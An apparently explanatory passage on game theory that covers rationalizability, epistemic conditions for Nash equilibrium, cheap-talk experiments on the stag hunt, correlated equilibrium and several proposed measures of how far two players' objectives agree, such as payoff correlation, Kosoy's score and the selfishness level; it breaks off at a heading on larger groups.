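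Bernheim's example has four actions per player, but no chain of beliefs can justify the fourth. Without it the game is:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 0, **7** | 2, 5 | **7**, 0 |
| **y** | 5, 2 | **3**, **3** | 5, 2 |
| **z** | **7**, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, **7** |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose y. But the row player can justify x by expecting the column player to choose z. The column player would choose z if it expected the row player to choose z. The row player would choose z if it expected the column player to choose x. And the column player would choose x if it expected the row player to choose x. This chain of expectations can repeat forever without either player being irrational, so x and z are rationalizable, as is y.

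Bernheim added that the players might prefer to rule out their equilibrium actions. If both stick to x and z and are equally good at outguessing each other, each averages 3.5, compared with 3 in equilibrium. This arrangement would be fragile, though, because a player whose opponent is equally likely to choose x or z could get 5 by choosing y.

Rationalizability rules out more in some games than in others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it leaves only defection, since no belief justifies cooperating. In the stag hunt and matching pennies it rules out nothing. In the stag hunt, for example, one hunter can go after stag and the other after hare, each reasoning soundly, even though at least one of them is wrong about what the other will do.

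### What the players would have to know

Common knowledge of rationality isn't enough to guarantee a Nash equilibrium, but *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) begins with a simple case in which players do reach one. If every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then each is best-responding and they are at an equilibrium. The players don't need to know that the others are rational, but knowing what the others will do is a strong assumption.

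Their theorem for two players instead assumes that the players know each other's beliefs. Each player picks one action without randomising, and a mixed strategy describes what the other player believes about that choice. If both players know the payoff table, and each knows that the other is rational and what the other believes, then the two beliefs form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof uses two players, Rowena and Colin. Colin knows Rowena's payoffs, what she believes about him and that she is rational, so every action he thinks she might choose must be a best response to her belief. His belief about her, read as a mixed strategy, is therefore a best response to her belief about him. The same argument with the roles exchanged completes the proof.

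Common knowledge is not needed here, which surprised game theorists, who had often assumed it was. Aumann and Brandenburger list many earlier authors, including themselves, who had written as if it were needed.

Under the theorem, the players' beliefs form an equilibrium, but their actions may not. Suppose each stag hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability 3/4, and each knows that the other thinks so. The hunters satisfy every condition of the theorem. Each is indifferent between stag and hare, so one may hunt stag while the other hunts hare, which is not an equilibrium.

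With three or more players, even knowing each other's beliefs isn't enough to guarantee an equilibrium. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while a third player, Matt, watches. Matt can take a sure 2, or bet that the pennies will match, which pays 3 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong. In the only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each play heads half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 on average and Matt takes the 2.

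Suppose Matt thinks Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to show either side, but also thinks their pennies will match with probability 3/4. His bet is then worth 2.25, so he makes it. All three players are rational, any two of them agree about the third, and everyone may know all of this. Yet it is not an equilibrium for Rowena and Colin to mix evenly and Matt to bet, because if the two mixed independently, Matt would do better to take the 2. He bets only because he believes their choices are correlated. Correlation also matters in the three-player coin game, where coordinated opponents could do more damage.

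Aumann and Brandenburger rule this out with two further requirements. The players must have a common prior, meaning their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. Their beliefs about each other's actions must also be common knowledge. Neither requirement can be dropped. Matt's belief can be common knowledge and still differ from equilibrium if the players lack a common prior. Players who have a common prior can also fail to be at an equilibrium, even if they know each other's beliefs, know that they know them, and so on to any finite depth.

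These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident. The theorems show what players would need to know about each other's expectations, but not how they would come to know it or how often players meet the conditions. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what the dealer expects because he has seen the dealer's statistics on how customers bargain, though they say they don't want to make too much of it.

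### Choosing among equilibria

Shared expectations may come from the game itself. If it has a single equilibrium that everyone finds obvious, each player may expect the others to play it. This is less likely to work when there are several equilibria. Bernheim uses Schelling's puzzle of two people who must meet in New York without having arranged where. In Bernheim's telling, locals go to Grand Central Station and tourists go to the Empire State Building, so two locals meet and so do two tourists. A local and a tourist who each follow their own custom miss each other, although meeting at either place would be an equilibrium. They could still miss each other if they knew each other's customs, because each might defer to the other.

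A player unsure which of two equilibria the others expect may choose an action that belongs to neither. Suppose three friends can each go to the station or the tower, and each gets 1 for every friend they meet. One of them can also stay at home, which is worth 1.5. All going to the station is an equilibrium, and so is all going to the tower, since each friend then gets 2. But if the one who can stay at home expects one friend at the station and the other at the tower, going to either place is worth only 1, so staying at home is best.

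The equilibria in the stag hunt aren't equally attractive, which could help the players choose between them, but two plausible criteria favour different equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player gets more in it than in any other, which favours stag. Risk dominance takes into account how much players lose if they're wrong. In games like this one, it compares the product of the players' losses from departing alone from each equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Each hunter would lose 1 by departing from the stag equilibrium and 3 by departing from the hare equilibrium. The products are 1 and 9, so hare is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this, the risk-dominant choice is the better one for a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either animal.

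In a 1988 book on equilibrium selection, Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave priority to payoff dominance in two-player games with two actions each. According to *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), they thought free communication might not help players reach the better equilibrium, and they did not base the priority on it. They argued that anyone who considers payoff dominance essential to rationality has to build it into the concept of rationality from the start.

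Robert Aumann explained why talk might fail in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), using a slightly different stag hunt:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | **9**, **9** | 0, 8 |
| **Hare** | 8, 0 | **7**, **7** |

In Skyrms's version, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other player does, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. In Aumann's, a hare hunter gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 otherwise. So whatever a player plans to do, it wants the other to hunt stag and will promise to hunt stag itself. Aumann concluded that the promise carries no information. This argument convinced Harsanyi, who by 1995 had given up payoff dominance and proposed selecting equilibria by risk dominance alone.

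Joseph Farrell thought Aumann's argument compelling if players decide what to do before they speak, but much less clear if they speak first. A player who expects the other to believe a promise to hunt stag does best by keeping it, since keeping it yields 9 and breaking it yields 8.

Experiments with people have given conflicting results. Clark and colleagues had 160 people in Manchester play for money over ten rounds, with a new partner each round and neutral labels instead of "stag" and "hare". In a game where hare was a safe option, pairs reached the stag equilibrium 2 per cent of the time without messages and 70 per cent of the time when both players could first announce a plan. In a game with Aumann's structure, messages raised the figure only from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent, and the share of pairs who ended at no pure equilibrium rose from 27 to 47 per cent. Even when both players had announced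 stag, they chose it less than half the time.

Charness (2000) got almost the opposite result in Barcelona, reported in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*. One player in each pair sent a written message, and then both chose. With payoffs ten times Aumann's, the pairs reached the stag equilibrium 86 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent without messages. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, 79 per cent of senders promised to cooperate but only 12 per cent of those did, so senders didn't simply feel bound by what they had written. When Charness made senders choose an action before writing the message, behaviour came closer to Aumann's prediction, as Farrell's argument implies.

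In both games, hunting stag is the better choice only if the other player does so with a probability above 7/8, so the size of the risk doesn't explain the gap between the two cities. Both players sent messages in Manchester and only one did in Barcelona, but earlier experiments with a safe hare option had found two-way messages more effective than one-way messages. The results show that Aumann's reasoning can't settle the matter by itself. A promise that a player would make regardless of what they planned to do may still change what the other expects, and in a stag hunt each player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do.

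### Correlated equilibrium

Players can also coordinate by responding to a shared signal, an idea Aumann introduced in 1974 as correlated equilibrium. A device picks an outcome at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each player only which action to take. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying alone, given what its instruction reveals about the other players' instructions.

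Traffic lights work this way. Albrecht and colleagues give payoffs for two vehicles on a collision course, each of which can go or yield:

| | Go | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | 0, 0 | **7**, **2** |
| **Yield** | **2**, **7** | 6, 6 |

The game has two pure equilibria, in which one driver goes and the other yields. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver goes with probability 1/3. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver's expected payoff is about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine.

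An ordinary traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver gets green half the time. A driver with green expects the other to yield, and so gets 7 by going rather than 6 by yielding. A driver with red expects the other to go, and so gets 2 by yielding rather than 0 by going. Both therefore obey the light, and they never crash. But each averages only 4.5, slightly less than in the mixed equilibrium, because they never reach the outcome in which both yield and each gets 6.

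Suppose the lights also have a phase in which both are red, and all three phases are equally likely. A driver with green still knows that the other has red. A driver with red knows only that the other is equally likely to have green or red. Yielding is worth (2 + 6)/2 = 4 and going is worth (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5, so the driver yields. Each driver now averages (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5, which is more than both could average in any Nash equilibrium or by using a public signal to alternate between Nash equilibria.

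The improvement depends on each driver seeing only one light, because uncertainty about the other light makes yielding worthwhile. If both drivers could see that both lights were red, each would expect the other to yield, and would go.

Suppose both lights are red with probability r, and each driver has the only green light for half of the remaining time. A driver who sees red will obey it only if r is at most 1/2. When r is exactly 1/2, each driver averages 5.25. When r is higher, the other driver is so likely to yield that going on red gives a higher expected payoff than obeying. No signal can give both drivers the 6 they would get by always yielding.

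Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, one in which players learn nothing about the others' instructions from their own. Aumann showed in 1987 that rationality gives more support to the wider concept than to Nash equilibrium. As Aumann and Brandenburger summarise the result, if the players have a common prior and are rational in every possible state of the world, the overall distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium, but it need not be a Nash equilibrium. The signal can be anything the players have noticed that is related to what the others will do.

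A signal changes what the players know, but not their payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player told to cooperate would get more by defecting, whatever the other player had been told, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both to defect.

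## Measuring how far players' objectives agree

Schelling's geometrical test distinguishes pure conflict and pure common interest from mixed-motive games, but it gives no way to compare how aligned the players are in two mixed-motive games. In 2021 Turner asked in an online discussion what number could measure this, and what more you would need to know besides the payoff table in a game with two actions per player. The replies proposed about half a dozen measures, which give conflicting results even for the stag hunt.

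### What the number should do

Stavrianos and Turner wanted the number to be highest in common-payoff games and lowest in constant-sum games. This is impossible when the payoffs are the same whatever anybody does, because the game is then both common-payoff and constant-sum. One participant thought the players in such a game were perfectly aligned, since the world is always as good as it could be for them. Another, Vanessa Kosoy, thought the number should be undefined there, like 0/0.

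The number should also stay the same if we rescale either player's payoffs, since their units are arbitrary. For example, if we multiply the column player's payoffs in matching pennies by ten, the payoffs in each cell add up to 9 or −9. The game is no longer constant-sum, but it is still pure conflict.

Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) prove in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* that every two-player game of pure conflict is a zero-sum game in different units. They assume that whenever one player prefers one pair of mixed strategies to another, the other player has the opposite preference, so −u₁ and u₂ rank all pairs of mixed strategies the same way. An expected-payoff scale for a given ranking is unique except for its zero and unit, so u₂ = −αu₁ + β for some positive α. Game theorists had relied on this result since the 1950s, but nobody proved it even for finite games until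 2009. A measure of agreement that changes with the units would give different scores to games that are all pure conflict.

Turner also expected the number to depend on which player's alignment with the other is being measured. If one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperates and the other always defects, the cooperator seems aligned with the defector, but not the reverse. This example depends on the players' actions as well as their payoffs. Turner was therefore asking both how far the players' interests coincide and how far each player's actions serve the other's interests.

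### Payoff correlation

The most familiar candidate is the statistical correlation between the two players' payoffs. If outcome a has weight w(a), the weights add up to 1, and ūᵢ is player i's weighted average payoff, then

ρ = Σ w(a)(u₁(a) − ū₁)(u₂(a) − ū₂) / √[Σ w(a)(u₁(a) − ū₁)² × Σ w(a)(u₂(a) − ū₂)²]

With equal weights on the four outcomes, each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma averages 2.25. When both cooperate, each is 0.75 above average, so the product of the two deviations is 0.5625. When both defect, each is 1.25 below average, so the product is 1.5625. When only one defects, the defector is 2.75 above average and the cooperator 2.25 below, so the product is −6.1875. Two of the four outcomes are of this last kind, so the four products add up to −10.25. Each player's squared deviations add up to 14.75, so the correlation between their payoffs is −10.25/14.75, or about −0.69.

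In the stag hunt, the products are 2.25 when both hunt stag, 0.25 when both hunt hare, and −1.25 in each mismatched outcome. They add up to 0 because the outcomes that are good or bad for both hunters balance the ones that are good for only one. The hunters can still affect each other, since a stag hunter's payoff depends entirely on what the other hunter does.

Correlation does not change when we rescale either player's payoffs. It is 1 or −1 exactly when Schelling's points lie on a straight rising or falling line, so it also gives the right answers at the two extremes.

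Its main weakness is that it weights all outcomes equally. Turner objected that this includes outcomes nobody would choose, and gave an example in which both players have a dominant action. If both use it, each gets 2. If only one does, each gets 1. If neither does, one gets −0.5 and the other gets 0.5. But the correlation in this game is 0.93, so the one outcome with opposed payoffs lowers it only slightly.

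A larger table makes the objection stronger. Suppose that in the stag hunt the column player can also give away an heirloom, with payoffs of 100 to the row player and −1 to the column player, whatever the row player does. The column player would never do this, because hunting hare always gives them 3. But the correlation across the six outcomes is −0.80, compared with 0 before. Even listing the same action twice can change the correlation. If the original table has separate entries for brown and white hares for both players, with identical payoffs, the correlation falls from 0 to −0.11.

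We could instead weight each outcome by how often it happens. If each hunter hunts stag a quarter of the time, the correlation between their payoffs is −0.125, and if each does so three quarters of the time, it is 0.25. If both always hunt stag, their payoffs never vary and the correlation is undefined. This weighting removes the irrelevant outcomes, but the same two hunters can seem opposed or in agreement depending on how they play.

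Correlation is also symmetric, so it cannot show that one player helps the other but is harmed in return. Suppose one neighbour can practise the drums, which raises the drummer's payoff by 1 and lowers the other neighbour's by 1. The other neighbour can tidy their shared garden, which raises both payoffs by 1. If each maximizes their own payoff, the gardener helps the drummer and the drummer harms the gardener. The correlation between their payoffs across the four possible outcomes is 0.

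### The gap between the players' best cases

Stavrianos proposed a measure based on two inequalities:

social welfare reached ≤ highest possible social welfare ≤ sum of the players' best-case values

The Stavrianos score is the middle quantity minus the one on the right. It is never positive, and it is 0 exactly when a single outcome gives every player its best-case value. The Prisoner's Dilemma scores 6 − 10 = −4. The stag hunt scores 8 − 8 = 0, which on this measure is perfect agreement.

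The two measures disagree about the stag hunt because they use different parts of the payoff table. Both hunters prefer catching a stag together to any other outcome, and this determines the Stavrianos score. The payoff to a hunter who goes after stag alone doesn't affect that score, but the two outcomes in which this happens account for half the weight in the correlation.

A score of 0 means that some outcome is best for every player. That outcome is an equilibrium, but the players may not reach it. If both hunt hare, the three quantities in the inequalities are 6, 8 and 8. Stavrianos attributes the gap between the first two to poor coordination and any gap between the last two to conflicting interests, so here the whole shortfall comes from poor coordination.

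This division works less well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the quantities at equilibrium are 2, 6 and 10. The first gap, 4, counts as a coordination loss under the inequalities, but it is caused by the conflict between the players' interests. Each would defect even if certain that the other would cooperate.

The Stavrianos score also depends on the units of the payoffs. Matching pennies scores −2, but −20 if the players bet ten times as much. The −2 is better than the Prisoner's Dilemma's score, although matching pennies is a game of pure conflict. Rescaling each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 fixes both problems. Matching pennies then scores −1, the Prisoner's Dilemma −0.8 and the stag hunt 0, the order one would expect. But each player's scale now depends on its best and worst outcomes, however unlikely they are.

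Stavrianos acknowledged a related problem, that adding an implausible but hugely beneficial outcome, such as winning the lottery, can change the score drastically. In the stag hunt with the extra heirloom action, for example, the highest social welfare is 99 and the best-case values add up to 104, so the score drops from 0 to −5 because of something the column player would never do.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod had used a similar reference point in 1970, as Hausken (2007) explains in *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria*. Axelrod's measure starts from what each player gets if they fail to agree. On a graph of the two players' payoffs, this point and the point where both would get their best payoff are opposite corners of a rectangle. The conflict of interest is the fraction of the rectangle's area that represents pairs of demands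 no outcome can satisfy. Rescaling either player's payoffs doesn't change this fraction, because it is a ratio of areas.

In one of Hausken's examples, the players get 1 and 2 if they disagree, 4 and 3 in one equilibrium, and 3 and 4 in another. The rectangle has an area of 6, and the demands that cannot both be met occupy an area of 1, so the conflict of interest is 1/6. Giving each player an extra action, with possible payoffs of up to 6 for one player and 5 for the other, raises the conflict of interest to 2/3. Hausken argues that the added payoffs are irrelevant because neither player can make the other go along with them.

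Hausken also disputes Axelrod's link between conflicting interests and conflictful behaviour. If player 2's disagreement payoff rises from 2 to 3, Axelrod's measure doubles to 1/3. Player 2 then loses nothing by holding out for its preferred equilibrium. But player 1 can see this and should give way, so Hausken expects less open conflict.

### How well one player serves another

Kosoy's measure addresses the other half of Turner's question. It takes player A's strategy as given and asks how good player B's strategy is for A, on a scale from the worst B could have done to the best:

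score of B towards A = [u_A(s_A, s_B) − min] / [max − min]

Here min and max are the lowest and highest values of u_A(s_A, s′_B) over all strategies s′_B available to B. The score is 0 if B's strategy gives A the lowest of these payoffs and 1 if it gives A the highest. B's own payoffs do not appear in the formula, although they may affect which strategy B chooses.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates scores 1 towards the other and a player who defects scores 0, whatever the other does. If only one of them cooperates, the scores differ, as Turner wanted. This table compares the three measures, with the earlier example of two drivers choosing a side of the road as a common-payoff game:

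| Game | Payoff correlation | Stavrianos score | Kosoy scores at pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | −1 | −2 | No pure equilibrium |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.69 | −4 | 0 for both |
| Drummer and gardener | 0 | −1 | 0 for the drummer, 1 for the gardener |
| Stag hunt | 0 | 0 | 1 for both at stag, undefined at hare |
| Two drivers | 1 | 0 | 1 for both |

The score is undefined when both hunt hare because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does, so the partner can neither help nor harm. It is also undefined in the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies. Kosoy suggested letting B choose after seeing A's move. In matching pennies, B would then always win and score 0.

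Someone who deliberately loses at matching pennies scores 1 on Kosoy's measure, so a player can be perfectly aligned with its opponent even in a constant-sum game. Turner had not realised this beforehand but thought it was right, and accepted the measure as a solution.

Another participant thought Kosoy's measure solved a different problem. It rates one choice, whereas people who call an AI system aligned mean that the system would act in ways that suit them across a wide range of situations. The critic also pointed out that if B maximises its own payoff, B scores 0 in constant-sum games and 1 in common-payoff games, so the score would measure B's incentives.

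This version misses the players' common interest in the Prisoner's Dilemma. B's best response there always scores 0, as in pure conflict, even though both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the stag hunt, B's best response scores 0 if A hunts stag with a probability between 0 and three quarters, and 1 if the probability is higher. B's incentive to help A therefore depends on what B expects A to do, which no single number for the game can capture.

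### Whether the question makes sense

One participant thought Turner's question was ill-posed because payoffs already include any concern for the other player, so nothing is left to measure once the payoffs are fixed. In this view, alignment could only describe how a player turns the results of a game, such as money or points, into payoffs.

Turner replied that the payoffs measure how good each outcome is for each player, without assuming that players always maximise them. If you and a partner are both hunting stag, one partner might carry on, while another might switch to hare, lowering their own payoff as well as yours. The payoff table is the same in both cases, but the first partner seems more aligned with you. The critics answered that an agent can be mistaken about how to get what it wants, but if it consistently acts against a goal, it is hard to see in what sense it has that goal.

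The objection makes Kosoy's measure harder to interpret when a player acts against its own payoffs, but it does not affect how far the payoffs themselves coincide, which Schelling's test already determines at the extremes. If the payoffs are only points, they do not determine how much the players care about each other. A measure called the selfishness level grades a game by how much they would have to care before its best outcome became an equilibrium.

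### Splitting a game into shared and opposed parts

Instead of scoring a game directly, we can divide it into a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, use this split for two players whose payoffs are in money and who can pay each other:

(u₁, u₂) = ((u₁ + u₂)/2, (u₁ + u₂)/2) + ((u₁ − u₂)/2, (u₂ − u₁)/2)

The shared part gives both players the average of their payoffs. The zero-sum part gives each player its own payoff minus that average. No other split is possible, because the zero-sum payoffs add up to zero, so the shared part must divide the players' total payoff equally between them.

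Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with two hot-dog sellers who each choose between an airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they want 100. Seller 1 makes $1 on each hot dog and seller 2 makes $2. If both choose the same place, they split its customers equally.

| Seller 1, seller 2 | Profits | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | 20, 40 | 30, 30 | −10, 10 |
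| Airport, beach | 40, 200 | 120, 120 | −80, 80 |
| Beach, airport | 100, 80 | 90, 90 | 10, −10 |
| Beach, beach | 50, 100 | 75, 75 | −25, 25 |

The beach is the dominant choice for both sellers, so in equilibrium seller 1 makes 50 and seller 2 makes 100. They would make the most in total if seller 1 went to the airport and seller 2 to the beach, but seller 1 would then make only 40.

Kalai and Kalai propose a division called the coco (cooperative-competitive) value. It adds the best outcome of the shared part, 120 each, to the players' worst-case values in the opposed part. These are −25 and 25, because each seller does best in that part by going to the beach. The coco value is therefore 95 for seller 1 and 145 for seller 2. To reach it, seller 1 goes to the airport and seller 2 pays seller 1 $55. Each ends up $45 better off than in equilibrium.

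The coco value tells the sellers how to divide their gains, but it does not measure how far their interests agree. For that, Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2022), in *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*, use the relative size of the two parts. Let dᵢ be the difference between player i's payoff in an outcome and its average payoff. With two players, their index is

index = Σ(d₁ − d₂)² / [2 Σ(d₁² + d₂²)]

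where the sums run over the outcomes. It is the fraction of the variation in payoffs that belongs to the opposed part, so it is 0 in a common-payoff game and 1 in a zero-sum game. When both players' payoffs vary by the same amount, it equals (1 − ρ)/2. The index is therefore 0.85 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.5 for the stag hunt, and in such games it contains the same information as the correlation.

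Demuynck and colleagues compare the hot-dog game, whose index is 0.514, with two other games that have the same coco value. In one, player 2 always gets 50 more than player 1, so they rank the outcomes identically and the index is 0. Their best outcome gives them 95 and 145, so neither has to pay the other. In the other game, whose index is 0.997, player 1 loses 180 and player 2 gains 420 at the outcome with the highest total, so player 2 would have to pay player 1 275 to reach the same division. Agreement would be much harder in this game without side payments.

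Some evidence links the index to behaviour. Demuynck and colleagues apply it to an experiment in which two people each divided 20 units between producing a common prize and fighting over it. When the experimenters made a player's share of the prize more sensitive to fighting, the index rose from 0.236 to 0.433, and people fought more and earned less.

However, the index fails the rescaling test. If we multiply the column player's payoffs in matching pennies by ten, the index falls from 1 to about 0.60, while the correlation stays at −1. This sensitivity to scale is acceptable if the payoffs are amounts of money that both players value equally, as Kalai and Kalai assume. Otherwise, correlation is the safer choice.

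*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) makes a different criticism of the split, that it does not separate the parts of a game that affect players' choices from the parts that do not, and proposes dividing games into potential, harmonic and nonstrategic parts instead. The nonstrategic part consists of payoffs a player cannot influence. For example, suppose we subtract 4 from each player's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma whenever the other player cooperates:

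| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | 0, **1** |
| **Defect** | **1**, 0 | **1**, **1** |

Defecting still earns a player 2 more if the other cooperates and 1 more if the other defects, so every best response is the same as before. But "cooperating" now harms the other player, and mutual defection is the best outcome for both. The correlation rises from −0.69 to 0.64, and the Stavrianos score from −4 to 0. Two games can therefore have the same best responses and equilibria even though the players' interests conflict in one and largely agree in the other.

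A measure based only on best responses would miss this difference. One participant in Turner's discussion suggested taking the cells that contain a best response for at least one player and finding the fraction of them that contain one for both. This gives one third for both versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also gives full agreement when Holmes and Moriarty want to get off at the same station but disagree about which, because meeting at either station is a best response for both.

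## How equilibria change when players partly share objectives

One way to see how agreement affects play is to take a single game and vary how much the players care about each other. The Prisoner's Dilemma suits this well. Suppose its table lists points, and each player's payoff is

(1 − λ) × own points + λ × the other player's points

where λ is the weight on the other player. At λ = 0 both players are selfish, and at λ = 1/2 they are in a common-payoff game. The two payoffs always add up to the total number of points, so social welfare is the same whether we count points or payoffs.

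### The Prisoner's Dilemma with concern for the other player

The payoffs are now:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 5λ, 5 − 5λ |
| **Defect** | 5 − 5λ, 5λ | 1, 1 |

If the other player defects, a player gets 5λ from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so cooperating is better when λ is above 0.2. If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 from cooperating and 5 − 5λ from defecting, so cooperating is better when λ is above 0.4.

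Below 0.2, each player defects whatever the other does, and they earn 2 points in total. Above 0.4, each cooperates whatever the other does, and they earn 6 in total. Between 0.2 and 0.4, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, so exactly one of them cooperates in each pure equilibrium. They then earn 5 in total.

| λ | Payoff to a lone defector | Payoff to a lone cooperator | Payoff correlation | Pure equilibria | Total points |
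|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | −0.69 | Both defect | 2 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 | −0.33 | Both defect, or one cooperates | 2 or 5 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.06 | One cooperates | 5 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 0.64 | One or both cooperate | 5 or 6 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Both cooperate | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | −0.69 | Both cooperate | 6 |

The correlations weight the four outcomes equally. They are the same at λ = 0 and λ = 1, because at λ = 1 each player cares only about the other's payoff, so the two have swapped payoffs. Each would now like to be the one who makes the sacrifice. These preferences conflict as much as before, but they lead both players to cooperate.

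In the middle range, the players face the new problem of deciding who should cooperate. At λ = 0.3, the lone defector gets 3.5 and the lone cooperator gets 1.5, so each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other cooperates. The two drivers on a collision course faced the same kind of choice.

There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3q + 1.5(1 − q) and defecting has 3.5q + (1 − q). These are equal when q = 1/2, so in this equilibrium both players cooperate half the time. All four outcomes are then equally likely, and the players together earn (6 + 5 + 5 + 2)/4 = 4.5 points on average, or 2.25 each.

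One player's equilibrium payoff can therefore be 1.5, 2.25 or 3.5. Cooperating guarantees 1.5, and no strategy guarantees more, because any mixture earns at most 1.5 against an opponent who defects. So the worst-case value is 1.5, and the best-case value is 3.5, the highest payoff in the table. As in the stag hunt, equilibrium payoffs range from the worst-case value to the best-case value, but here one player's best equilibrium is the other's worst.

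The mixed equilibrium in this range has each player cooperating with probability 5λ − 1, which rises from 0 at λ = 0.2 to 1 at λ = 0.4. This equilibrium treats the players alike, so it applies when they cannot agree on who gives way, and the total then rises smoothly from 2 to 6. If they can agree, the total jumps to 5 as soon as λ passes 0.2.

These thresholds depend on how players weigh each other's gains and losses. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) have each player add α times the logarithm of the other's payoff to the logarithm of its own, so that proportional changes in payoffs matter. Adding one point to every entry in the original table makes all the payoffs positive, as logarithms require. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium at α ≈ 0.29, compared with α ≈ 0.67 when players use the points directly. The threshold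 is lower because a defector raises its own points by half, from 4 to 6, but cuts the other's by three quarters, from 4 to 1.

### High correlation with a bad equilibrium

Raising λ from 0 to 1/2 raises both the payoff correlation and the points earned in the best equilibrium. In other games, however, a high correlation does not ensure a good equilibrium. One example is the Traveler's Dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994.

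An airline has lost two travellers' identical souvenirs and asks each traveller to claim a value, which must be a whole number from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, the airline pays both travellers that amount. If they differ, it pays the lower claimant the lower claim plus 2, and the other traveller the lower claim minus 2.

If both claim 100, each gets 100. But either could claim 99 and get 101, leaving the other with 97. The best response to 99 is 98, which pays 100, and the best response to 98 is 97. The undercutting continues until both claim 2, when a traveller who claimed more would get 0.

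No other pair of claims is an equilibrium. If the claims differ, the higher claimant would gain by matching the lower one. If they are equal and above 2, either traveller would gain 1 by claiming 1 less. Randomizing over claims doesn't produce another equilibrium, because whoever might make the highest claim could do better with a lower one. So in equilibrium the travellers get 4 in total, when they could have had 200.

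Yet the correlation between the two travellers' payoffs, with all 9,801 outcomes weighted equally, is just over 0.985. It is high because both payoffs depend on the lower claim, which varies by up to 98, while the payoffs never differ from each other by more than 4. But the travellers' interests conflict when one expects the other to claim 100 and must choose between 100 and 99, because claiming 99 raises that traveller's payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 3. The correlation mainly reflects the large differences in payoff between high and low claims, which don't affect this choice. Raising the maximum claim can bring the correlation arbitrarily close to 1 without changing the equilibrium.

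By contrast, full cooperation is an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma at λ = 0.4, where the correlation is only 0.64.

### The selfishness level

Whether a good outcome is an equilibrium depends on what each player could gain by leaving it. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, build a measure on this. They add α times social welfare to every player's payoff:

new payoffᵢ = payoffᵢ + α × social welfare

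The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some social optimum, meaning an outcome with the highest possible social welfare, is a pure Nash equilibrium. If no such α exists, the level is infinite.

In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, if the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 + 6α by cooperating and 5 + 5α by defecting. Cooperating is at least as good when α is 2 or more, so the selfishness level is 2. In the Traveler's Dilemma, if the other player claims 100, a player gets 100 + 200α by claiming 100 and 101 + 198α by claiming 99. Claiming 100 is at least as good when α is 1/2 or more. Claiming less than 99 brings no personal gain over claiming 100, so the selfishness level is 1/2.

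Both calculations divide the deviator's gain by the loss in social welfare. The defector gains 2 and reduces the total by 1, while the undercutting traveller gains 1 and reduces it by 2. Apt and Schäfer call this ratio the appeal factor of a deviation. The selfishness level is the largest appeal factor among the profitable deviations from a social optimum. If there are several optima, we exclude any from which a player would gain by moving to another optimum, then use the one whose largest appeal factor is smallest.

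The level can exceed 1 because the new payoffs add up to more than the original total. We can rescale them to match that total, which for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a level of 2, means dividing by 5. Each player's payoff is then 1/5 of its own points plus 2/5 of both players' combined points, which equals 3/5 of its own points plus 2/5 of the other's. This corresponds to λ = 0.4, the threshold found above. For two players, the general conversion is λ = α/(1 + 2α), so the threshold for the Traveler's Dilemma is λ = 1/4.

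The level does not measure how bad the original equilibrium is. If mutual defection paid 0.1 instead of 1, the players would lose far more by both defecting, but the level would still be 2, because a player deciding whether to leave mutual cooperation does not compare it with mutual defection. Apt and Schäfer prove that for any positive selfishness level and any factor, there is a game with that level and an equilibrium that falls short of the optimum by that factor.

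The level is also meaningful only if the players' payoffs are on a common scale. Multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change it, but rescaling only one player's can. If we multiply the column player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma by ten, the highest total is 50, which occurs when only the column player defects. The row player would gain 1 by defecting too, but the total would fall by 39, to 11, so the level drops from 2 to 1/39.

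### Larger groups

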